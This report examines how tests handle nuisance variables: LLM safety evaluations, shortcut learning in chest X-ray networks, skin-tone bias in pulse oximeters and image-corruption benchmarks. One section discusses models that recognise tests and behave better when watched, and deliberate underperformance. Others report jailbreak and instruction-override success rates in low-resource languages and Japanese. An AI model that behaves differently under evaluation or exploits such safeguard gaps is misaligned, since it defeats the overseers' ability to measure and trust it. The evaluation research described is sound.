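In the United States, NIST has drafted guidance on benchmark tests of language models, known as AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes the practices as voluntary, so developers can decline to follow any recommendations it makes about wording. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gave the agency findings on the reliability of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

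A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers evaluators of agents to the NIST guidance. The document leaves out tests of safeguards, including automated refusal tests, so its advice doesn't cover the kind of test in which Zhou and colleagues found that one wording was not enough.

Developers therefore have much more freedom here than carmakers do under the US braking standard. The EU code doesn't list wordings, and a fixed list would soon end up in training data. A better rule might require developers to test several wordings of each request, have someone else write some of them, and report both the average result and the share of requests that failed in at least one wording.

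### When a test looks like a test

Twenty paraphrases of an artificial request may all look artificial, for example because the company has an invented name, the crucial email is the first one in the inbox, and nobody has made a typing error. These cues are another nuisance variable, because a model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

Test-like cues can also become a shortcut. If a developer trains a model to behave well mainly in scenarios that contain these cues, the cues predict which behaviour earns a reward. The model may then learn to behave well when it sees them and differently when they are missing. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until regulators exposed it in 2015. It recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while one was running. Volkswagen's engineers designed that software to do this, but a language model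 could learn a similar habit in training without anyone intending it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that wrote, during a test, that they seemed to be in one. Such a remark shows that the model noticed the test, but not that noticing changed its behaviour. A model could also notice without writing it down. To measure how the cues affect behaviour, a tester has to change them and keep the task the same.

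Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the scenarios it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80 per cent of the scenarios in an evaluation, the tester will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

The tester then makes the scenarios more realistic, with longer email threads and a real company's file structure, and the share that the model recognises as tests falls to 40 per cent. The measured rate rises to 6.4 per cent, although the model is the same. Extending the line to zero recognition gives 10 per cent, which is the rate to expect in real use if the model never mistakes real work for a test.

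In practice, the tester would have to estimate the recognition rate from the model's remarks or by asking the model afterwards. Realistic details may also affect behaviour for other reasons. With a longer email thread, for instance, a model may make more mistakes because it has more to read. The tester can check this by adding equally long threads that still look artificial. If misbehaviour rises just as much, length is the likelier cause.

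The EU code requires developers to address this problem but again does not specify how. It lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of risk. Its definition of deception includes a model deliberately doing worse when it detects an evaluation, which could hide a dangerous ability. Developers must use techniques that minimise this risk. They must also show that results hold outside the test, for example by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.

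Where appropriate, the code also gives evaluators access to a model's written reasoning and internal activity, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. That could help them tell whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Outsiders who can only send prompts and read the answers have to vary the scenarios themselves, and they can change only the cues they notice. A model trained on a large share of the internet, including many published benchmarks, may detect others.

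## Which languages a safety test covers

Developers mostly use English examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may learn to refuse a request in English but not the same request in Somali or Telugu. Safety tests can miss this because they are mostly in English too. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives this as a reason for a multilingual test that Singapore helped to lead.

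The language of a request is a nuisance variable, because it should not change whether the model refuses. It is harder to vary than wording or format. A tester who speaks only English can write and check twenty paraphrases of a request, but needs a Telugu speaker to check even one answer in Telugu. People speak thousands of languages, so someone has to choose a few, and the choice often depends on who is available to read the answers.

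### How far the gap has closed

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put harmful requests to GPT-4 in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from. The chance of getting past the model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent in English to 79 per cent. About 1.2 billion people speak such languages. That year, Deng and colleagues tested models with MultiJail, a set of multilingual prompts. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), they also found that harmful answers were more likely in low-resource languages.

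At least some newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still have a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with 75 harmful requests. None of them drew an unsafe answer in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, between five and eight did in each language, a total of 35 out of 375, or 9.3 per cent. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate in English of up to about 4 per cent, so the gap is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The test can't rank the other five languages, because the difference between five and eight failures could easily be chance. Software translated the requests and another small model graded the answers, so errors in either step could also have affected the result.

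In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), Lee, Maurya and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and Korean. Some prompts used tricks such as role play to get round safeguards. On these, the models' average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean, on a scale of 0 to 100. This may be partly because the team had refined the tricks in English, mostly on American models, and the tricks became less effective in translation.

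With plain requests, the five closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. The five general-purpose open models complied 6 points more often in Korean. The other four models, all Korean, had mixed results.

Some models refused harmless requests more often in Korean than in English, up to about twice as often, so a lower harm score in Korean doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognising harm. Korean has far more digital text than Somali or Yoruba, so these results don't show whether leading models have closed the gap in those languages. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in lower-resource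 languages and in prompts that mix languages.

### Nine languages besides English

The network of government AI institutes now called NAAIMES has published three joint tests. The second covered ten languages, and its first results appeared in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. The main aim was to develop methods, but the results are still informative.

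| Language | Institute that checked the answers | How often the automated grader disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% |
| French | France | 8.3% |
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% |

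The institutes wanted some languages with a lot of digital text and some with little, and they needed fluent staff for each one. Finding fluent staff seems to have mattered more than the number of speakers, since the list includes Telugu but not Hindi, Spanish or Arabic. Canada covered Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India, because no Indian institute took part.

The full list had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking*, the use of tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Some languages used only part of the list. Cantonese, for example, had 148 prompts. The teams combined human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The teams had to leave names, numbers, computer code and ciphers unchanged, and keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official translation. This made the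 prompts easier to compare but less natural, because a Farsi speaker would seldom ask a question full of English names. Some Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistake in the first translation carried over to the second.

A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Someone from the responsible institute then graded it again, and the human grade was the one used. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one reviewer. South Korea had four, who sometimes disagreed strongly and occasionally changed their own grades on a second reading.

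Across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time on average and the other 74 per cent. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 15 points overall. Differences on particular kinds of test were sometimes larger. In Japanese, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent in English. In French, the models' overall results were within about one point of English, but they were 8 to 10 points worse at resisting such attempts and 6 to 8 points better on questions about private information. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a tester who looked for weak safeguards only in low-resource languages would have missed one of the largest gaps.

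Some answers were safe only because the model hadn't understood the question. The reviewer marked many Telugu answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. If a model's Telugu improves, its answers could become more useful and more dangerous, and its safety score could fall.

The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin. The Cantonese test therefore shows how that model responds to Cantonese speakers, but not whether its answers would be safe if it wrote in Cantonese.

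### What the automated grader missed

The automated grader and the reviewers disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The grader often accepted these because of the warning. Details that should not matter could also change its verdict. For example, it judged an English story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition differently from the same story in Farsi, where the man had the Afghan name Perto.

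A grader can miss many failures even if its overall rate of disagreement with people is modest. On 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the grader caught 41 of them. For the other model, people judged 30 unacceptable, and the grader caught 11. Across both models, the grader disagreed with people on about 7 per cent of answers, but it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable ones. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. A tester who relied on the grader alone would have reported a failure rate of about 6 per cent instead of 14.

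The third joint test, in July 2025, studied AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in nine languages, about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The test added Hindi to the list and removed Cantonese and Malay.

The agents handled about 40 per cent of the English tasks safely, compared with 37 per cent in Hindi and 35 per cent in Kiswahili. Only one of the two models showed this advantage for English. In French, for example, one model did worse than in English (51 against 60 per cent) and the other did better (35 against 24 per cent). Software that failed after translation also affected the results, so these small differences are weak evidence about the safeguards.

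Automated graders did much worse on agents. One disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the second test, Kiswahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement, so a grader that works in a language on one task may fail in the same language on another.

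*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third test, but the lead institute ran and scored them with its own tools. The records don't show Kenya running a model in any of the tests. They also don't show whether Kenya chose this role, but it left the people best able to spot a bad verdict in Kiswahili with little control over the grader that made it.

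### Translation and local content

A faithful translation can still change what a prompt tests. One prompt in the second joint test was about the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that might be unlawful elsewhere was lawful there. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. If a model refused the English version and helped with the Malay one, the translation could explain the difference.

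Translating a test also leaves out dangers that its writers had no reason to consider. Kenya's ten tasks for the third test concerned frauds such as phishing and impersonation, and some mentioned M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used in Kenya. A test writer in California might never think of M-Pesa, and translating that writer's list into Kiswahili would not add it. When the Kenyan tasks were translated into Hindi, the translators replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, an Indian service. Seah and colleagues concede that such replacements were not always equivalent, so a fraud that depends on the details of M-Pesa might make little sense in the Hindi version.

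Lee and colleagues designed their Korean study to separate the effect of language from that of local content. They wrote 670 of their tasks in four versions, combining American or Korean details with English or Korean text. In one example, the American military site Groom Lake became South Korea's Anheung Test Site. Switching to Korean details lowered the harm score by about 4 points on average, less than half the effect of switching language. For two of the Korean models, language made less difference when the details were Korean. For those models, translating an American prompt into Korean would therefore not have let a tester predict the result for a fully local one.

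This method adapts American dangers to Korea, so it can't reveal a danger that has no American counterpart. KSAFE-MM, another benchmark that Lee and colleagues cite, uses new questions about subjects such as sensitive events in Korean history. Its local content made models more likely to give harmful answers. KSAFE-MM also used pictures, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the two results suggest that testers need both adapted prompts and prompts that local people write from scratch.

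### AILuminate and the languages developers claim

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI industry consortium. Its first full version, released in December 2024, was in English. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that French, Chinese and Hindi versions would follow in early 2025. The French version was out by February, when a press release on Business Wire said the other two would come later that year. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a trial of the Chinese version and a partnership with NASSCOM, India's technology trade association, to develop the Hindi one. The MLCommons page for the benchmark still lists both as in development.

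MLCommons doesn't explain in these announcements why it chose French, Chinese and Hindi. All three have many speakers and large markets, and the work with NASSCOM suggests that a local partner also matters. The joint test started with 400 of AILuminate's English prompts, so government staff translated parts of the benchmark into languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu before MLCommons offered them, though only for a one-off test.

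MLCommons recognises the limits of translation. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that MLCommons was exploring extensions for dangers specific to a region. For a newer benchmark that combines text and pictures, MLCommons is developing more than 7,000 prompts in Asia-Pacific languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The prompts are written to be locally relevant, and native speakers check them.

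MLCommons's *Robust Assessment Standard* describes work with Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, on criteria for adding African languages to a future benchmark. One criterion is how well models already perform in a language, because models and automated graders often handle African languages too poorly for the benchmark to work. This is a reasonable technical requirement, but it could exclude the languages in which people most need to know whether a model is safe.

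A test could also cover the languages that the developer lists as supported. One model in the second joint test officially supported only English, although it could respond in other languages. In the third test, one developer claimed multilingual abilities without naming any languages. Vij and colleagues suggest that developers test in the languages of the countries where they offer their models, especially the languages they officially support. If a test covered only supported languages, a developer could avoid difficult results by listing fewer.

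### Largest first or weakest first

Testing the largest languages first protects the most people per test. Hindi has about 600 million speakers and Farsi more than 60 million native speakers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of sensitive questions in Hindi and 5 per cent in Farsi, and everyone asks such questions equally often, Hindi speakers will still receive about twice as many harmful answers. Large languages usually also have more people to write and check prompts, so their results are more reliable.

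But a person who wants harmful help can choose the language. In this example, anyone with translation software can ask in Farsi, so the 5 per cent rate applies to English and Hindi speakers too. Starting with the languages that have the weakest safeguards also helps speakers of low-resource languages, whom a ranking by size would leave until last even though they number more than a billion in total. However, the language with the weakest safeguards is not always the most dangerous, because a model that barely understands it may give useless answers.

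The choice therefore depends on the risk. For bad medical advice or insults, where most of the harm falls on ordinary users, it makes sense to start with the most widely spoken languages. For help with weapons or cyberattacks, a tester should look for the language in which the model's safeguards are weakest but it can still give a useful answer.

Testers have to measure many languages to find those in which a model is unsafe, but a first pass takes little time and equipment. The Llama test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* covered six languages in about two hours on a consumer computer. Automated graders can make a model look safe in a language where it is unsafe, as the Japanese results show. Native speakers should therefore check a sample of answers in every language, including answers the grader accepted, before testers decide which languages to examine more closely.

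Publishing the results can also help people who want to misuse a model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) acknowledges that such research could identify languages in which models are more likely to comply with harmful requests, and reports mainly aggregate results for that reason. A tester could tell the developer first and publish the results for each language after a fix. That works for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but a developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

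## Hospital markings in X-rays and skin tone in pulse oximeters

In medicine, researchers have found some important nuisance variables only after teams had built their systems or hospitals had bought them. Neural networks trained to find pneumonia and COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied partly on signs of where the image came from. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passed through the skin, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients.

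### Pneumonia at three hospital groups

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the criteria for labelling possible cases as pneumonia were looser there.

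The team trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on new patients. The score in the table is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
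| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixed set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately. In the mixed set, nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and most of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, based on the hospital alone, would score 0.861.

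The team trained another network only to tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

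Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. They built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana.

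The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so it is uncertain how much worse the second network was there. It is much clearer that the gap between the two scores grew. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so its drop from 0.931 to 0.815 shows that the first figure was inflated, not that pooling the data had made the network worse.

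Testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network also correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The team noticed this only when they looked through the X-rays by hand.

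### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detection networks on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what the networks had learned.

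Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. Their second came from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first set did well on new X-rays from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish set also did much worse on the first set, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region.

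The researchers checked other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The images from scientific papers might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They next used software that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the answer. It sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the area around the shoulders. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed markers too.

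A highlighted marker may still have little effect on the diagnosis, so the researchers tested it with an *intervention*, an edit that changes one suspected shortcut and leaves the correct answer the same. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds more than the marker did, and none lowered them more. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

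A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network can use it and still pass. Zech and colleagues give the similar example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

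### What a committee could have listed

Suppose a careful committee with a radiologist, a technician and an imaging engineer had met before anyone trained these networks. It could probably have named most of the factors, though not all:

| Factor | Who could have named it |
|---|---|
| Different pneumonia rates at each hospital | Anyone who counted the labels |
| Side markers | The technicians who place them |
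| Portable scanners and their makers | The radiology department |
| Reversed black and white | Anyone who compared pictures from both departments |
| Arrows and other annotations | Anyone who knew that the pictures came from scientific papers |
| Position of the shoulders | Perhaps a technician |
| Image compression and processing | An imaging engineer, in general terms |
| Faint traces of the hospital across most of the picture | Probably nobody |

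In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that clinicians help design studies and identify features that a network might wrongly rely on. They also recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

But a good list helps little if developers don't consult it. Zech and colleagues described the side markers in 2018, yet teams still trained COVID-19 networks on mismatched sources in 2020. Listing the markers would also have solved only part of the problem, because covering them all would have left many other clues to the hospital.

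It therefore makes sense to treat the hospital itself as a factor, as agricultural researchers do with location when they repeat a trial in many places. The tester then doesn't have to name every difference between hospitals. Testing across hospitals catches clues that vary from one hospital to another, but it misses clues such as chest tubes, which doctors use everywhere.

Testers can also check a data set for particular shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither shortcut. This suggests medical expertise helps, although the result covers only the shortcuts the researchers tested for.

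### Low oxygen that the oximeter missed

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped onto a finger, shines light of different wavelengths through the skin and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from how much of each wavelength the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Skin tone is a nuisance variable because two people with the same blood oxygen should get the same reading, whatever their skin tone. Doctors can check the reading by taking blood from an artery.

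In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in the records of intensive-care patients from many hospitals. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a later laboratory study, quotes their main finding that, in two large groups, low oxygen that the oximeter missed was nearly three times as common in Black patients as in white patients.

Other hospital studies also found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients, but the differences were smaller. A study by Henry and colleagues, summarised in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, found missed low oxygen in 6.2 per cent of Black and 3.6 per cent of white intensive-care patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6 per cent of paired readings from Black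 children and 5.8 per cent from white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern among less severely ill patients in US veterans' hospitals.

Hospital records are a sample from real use, and they have the weaknesses Brunswik's critics would expect. Doctors take arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about, so the sample isn't typical. The blood draw and the oximeter reading are often minutes apart, and a patient's oxygen can change in that time. Sjoding and colleagues also pooled readings from several manufacturers' oximeters, so their result doesn't show which models were at fault.

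The records usually also contain a patient's race, but not a measurement of their skin tone. Crooks and colleagues found that in COVID-19 patients whose true oxygen saturation was 85 to 89 per cent, oximeters read too high by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. If skin tone were the only cause and race were a good guide to it, the error should be largest in Black patients. Poor circulation and other illnesses may also contribute.

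*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that low oxygen missed by pulse oximeters is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence to conclude firmly whether its effects on health differ by race.

Laboratory studies avoid several of these problems because researchers lower healthy volunteers' oxygen under controlled conditions. Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in volunteers with dark skin, and later found that the error was largest at very low oxygen levels. According to Sleep Review, clinicians had been reporting false readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s. So the effect of skin tone on readings was known long before Sjoding and colleagues published.

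### Two people out of ten

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, included skin tone in its advice to manufacturers. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013) recommended a study of at least ten people with a range of skin tones. At least two of them, or 15 per cent of the group if that was larger, should be "darkly pigmented".

Two people can't show whether an oximeter works equally well on dark skin, because any difference might be peculiar to them. The usual measure of accuracy can also hide a difference. It is the root mean square error,

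Aᵣₘₛ = √(average of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)²),

calculated over everyone in the study. Suppose the error is 2 points for eight people with lighter skin and 4.5 points for two people with darker skin, and everyone gives the same number of readings. The overall figure is

√((8 × 2² + 2 × 4.5²) ÷ 10) ≈ 2.7.

In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA gave 2 to 3 per cent as the typical figure for recently cleared oximeters, so this one would look normal even though its error is more than twice as large on dark skin. Squaring the errors also hides whether a reading was too high, which can delay treatment, or too low, which may lead to an unnecessary check.

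Outsiders also had trouble finding out who manufacturers had tested their devices on. AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of reporting participants' diversity in public summaries of cleared devices.

### Measuring skin tone

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, recommends testing with at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 pairs of readings, with blood oxygen between 70 and 100 per cent. Respiratory Therapy reports that an earlier FDA proposal asked for at least 24 people.

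Testers would sort participants by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. At least a quarter of participants would have to fall into each of three groups: shades 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. A study of 150 people would need at least 38 in the darkest group, compared with 23 under the 15 per cent rule. Each group would also have to be at least 40 per cent male and 40 per cent female.

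The draft adds a measurement by instrument, the *individual typology angle* (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*), in degrees,

where L* is the skin's lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* is how yellow it is. With b* at 15, skin with a lightness of 70 has an angle of about 53°, and skin with a lightness of 30 has one of about −53°. At least half of the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or lower at the forehead, so a manufacturer couldn't fill the group only with people at its lighter end.

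An oximeter would have to meet three criteria, each with statistical confidence:

- The overall Aᵣₘₛ is below 3 per cent.
- The average error differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two Monk groups when true oxygen is above 85 per cent, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 per cent.
- The same limits apply to the difference in average error across 100 degrees of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

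The second and third criteria would catch many of the differences that don't show in an overall figure, but an oximeter could still pass with an average error 0.8 points larger in Black patients. In the study of hospitalised children, oximeters with a gap of that size missed low oxygen much more often in Black patients.

The choice of scale affects who takes part and what a test can find. Race is easy to record but is a poor guide to a particular person's skin tone. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types, originally based on how easily skin burns or tans, and MedTech Dive reports that researchers have criticised it as inaccurate. The Monk scale covers more shades, but people judge it by eye, and a badly printed chart could put someone in the wrong group. Measuring skin colour with an instrument avoids that problem, but someone still has to choose where to measure. A person's forehead can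 be much darker than their fingertip, so the draft uses both.

Dividing ten shades into three groups is another choice. Larger groups give more reliable averages, but a study could meet the Monk quotas without including anyone of shade 10. The earlier proposal for 24 people covered all ten shades but had too few people of each to measure differences reliably. The draft also excludes people whose skin tone is uneven at the forehead or where the sensor goes.

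Tests on healthy volunteers also leave out poor circulation, which is common in intensive care. The FDA's advisers said in 2022 that it explains some of the difference between patients. The draft deals with poor circulation mainly through bench tests, so a manufacturer could meet all three criteria without testing the device on anyone who has both dark skin and poor circulation.

### Oximeters and AI devices in 2026

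The draft is not yet in force, and even the final version will be a recommendation that manufacturers can meet in other ways. The FDA published its priorities for fiscal year 2027 on 1 October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that final oximeter guidance is on the second-tier list, which the agency will work through if resources permit. The 2013 advice remains in place until the new guidance is final.

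Manufacturers have started to advertise accuracy across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an Aᵣₘₛ of 1.6 per cent across diverse skin tones for a newly cleared Philips sensor. That is a good overall figure, but buyers also need the average error for each skin-tone group.

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, on the same day as the oximeter draft, and the final version is on its top-priority list. Medical Device Developments reports that the AI draft covers transparency and bias throughout a device's life and recommends ways to reduce the risk of bias. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. Neither document sets binding rules on which conditions a manufacturer must vary.

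The FDA has general guidance for clinical studies of medical devices on evaluating and reporting results by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Those subgroups matter, but reporting by them would not necessarily have exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut. Reporting by hospital would have exposed it without any new X-rays. The network's score falls from 0.931 to 0.805 and 0.733 when each hospital is scored separately, because knowing the hospital doesn't help a network rank patients within it. A manufacturer could report results by department and scanner in the same way.

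This wouldn't have worked for the first COVID-19 data set, in which one source had only positive cases and the other only negative ones. For such a data set, a regulator would have to ask for both positive and negative cases from each hospital before the subgroup results could be informative.

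## Whether varying listed factors catches unlisted shortcuts

Scoring an X-ray network separately for each hospital can expose a shortcut even if the tester doesn't know which mark identifies the hospital. Most tests vary a list of narrower conditions, and a model may rely on something that isn't listed. Researchers have studied this problem mainly with image classifiers, networks that label pictures by what they show, because they can add a shortcut to the pictures and then check whether a test finds it.

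### Two kinds of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They distorted the training pictures, for example by blurring them, rotating them, lowering the contrast or adding noise. A network trained on one distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

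This ability rarely carried over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look similar to a person, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

The researchers then trained networks on eight kinds of picture at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise. These networks did well on all eight kinds, but were right only 11 to 14 per cent of the time on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored over 70 per cent. Anyone who tested only the eight listed conditions would have thought these networks very robust.

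People coped better than standard networks with most of the distortions, including many they could never have seen. So broad robustness is possible, but training these networks on a list of distortions didn't produce it. Geirhos and colleagues add that possible distortions are unlimited, so nobody can train on them all.

### Fifteen listed corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to a standard collection of photographs. The list includes three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and damage from JPEG compression. They chose corruptions that often occur in real pictures, and a program can add each of them to any photograph. They expected better results on such a varied list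 to indicate better robustness in general.

A developer could defeat the test's purpose by training on the listed factors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their benchmark, but allowed training on other distortions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this rule isn't enough. They trained networks on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of the same photograph, which look rather like motion blur. These networks did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, though their training included no blur. Training on changes of colour didn't help. A developer can therefore follow the rule and still prepare for the test, perhaps without realising it.

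The three researchers then trained networks with 512 different combinations of nine simple alterations and measured how closely the altered pictures resembled each listed corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks tended to make fewer errors when the resemblance was closer (a rank correlation above 0.6). Only a small share of the training pictures had to resemble the corruption for errors to fall.

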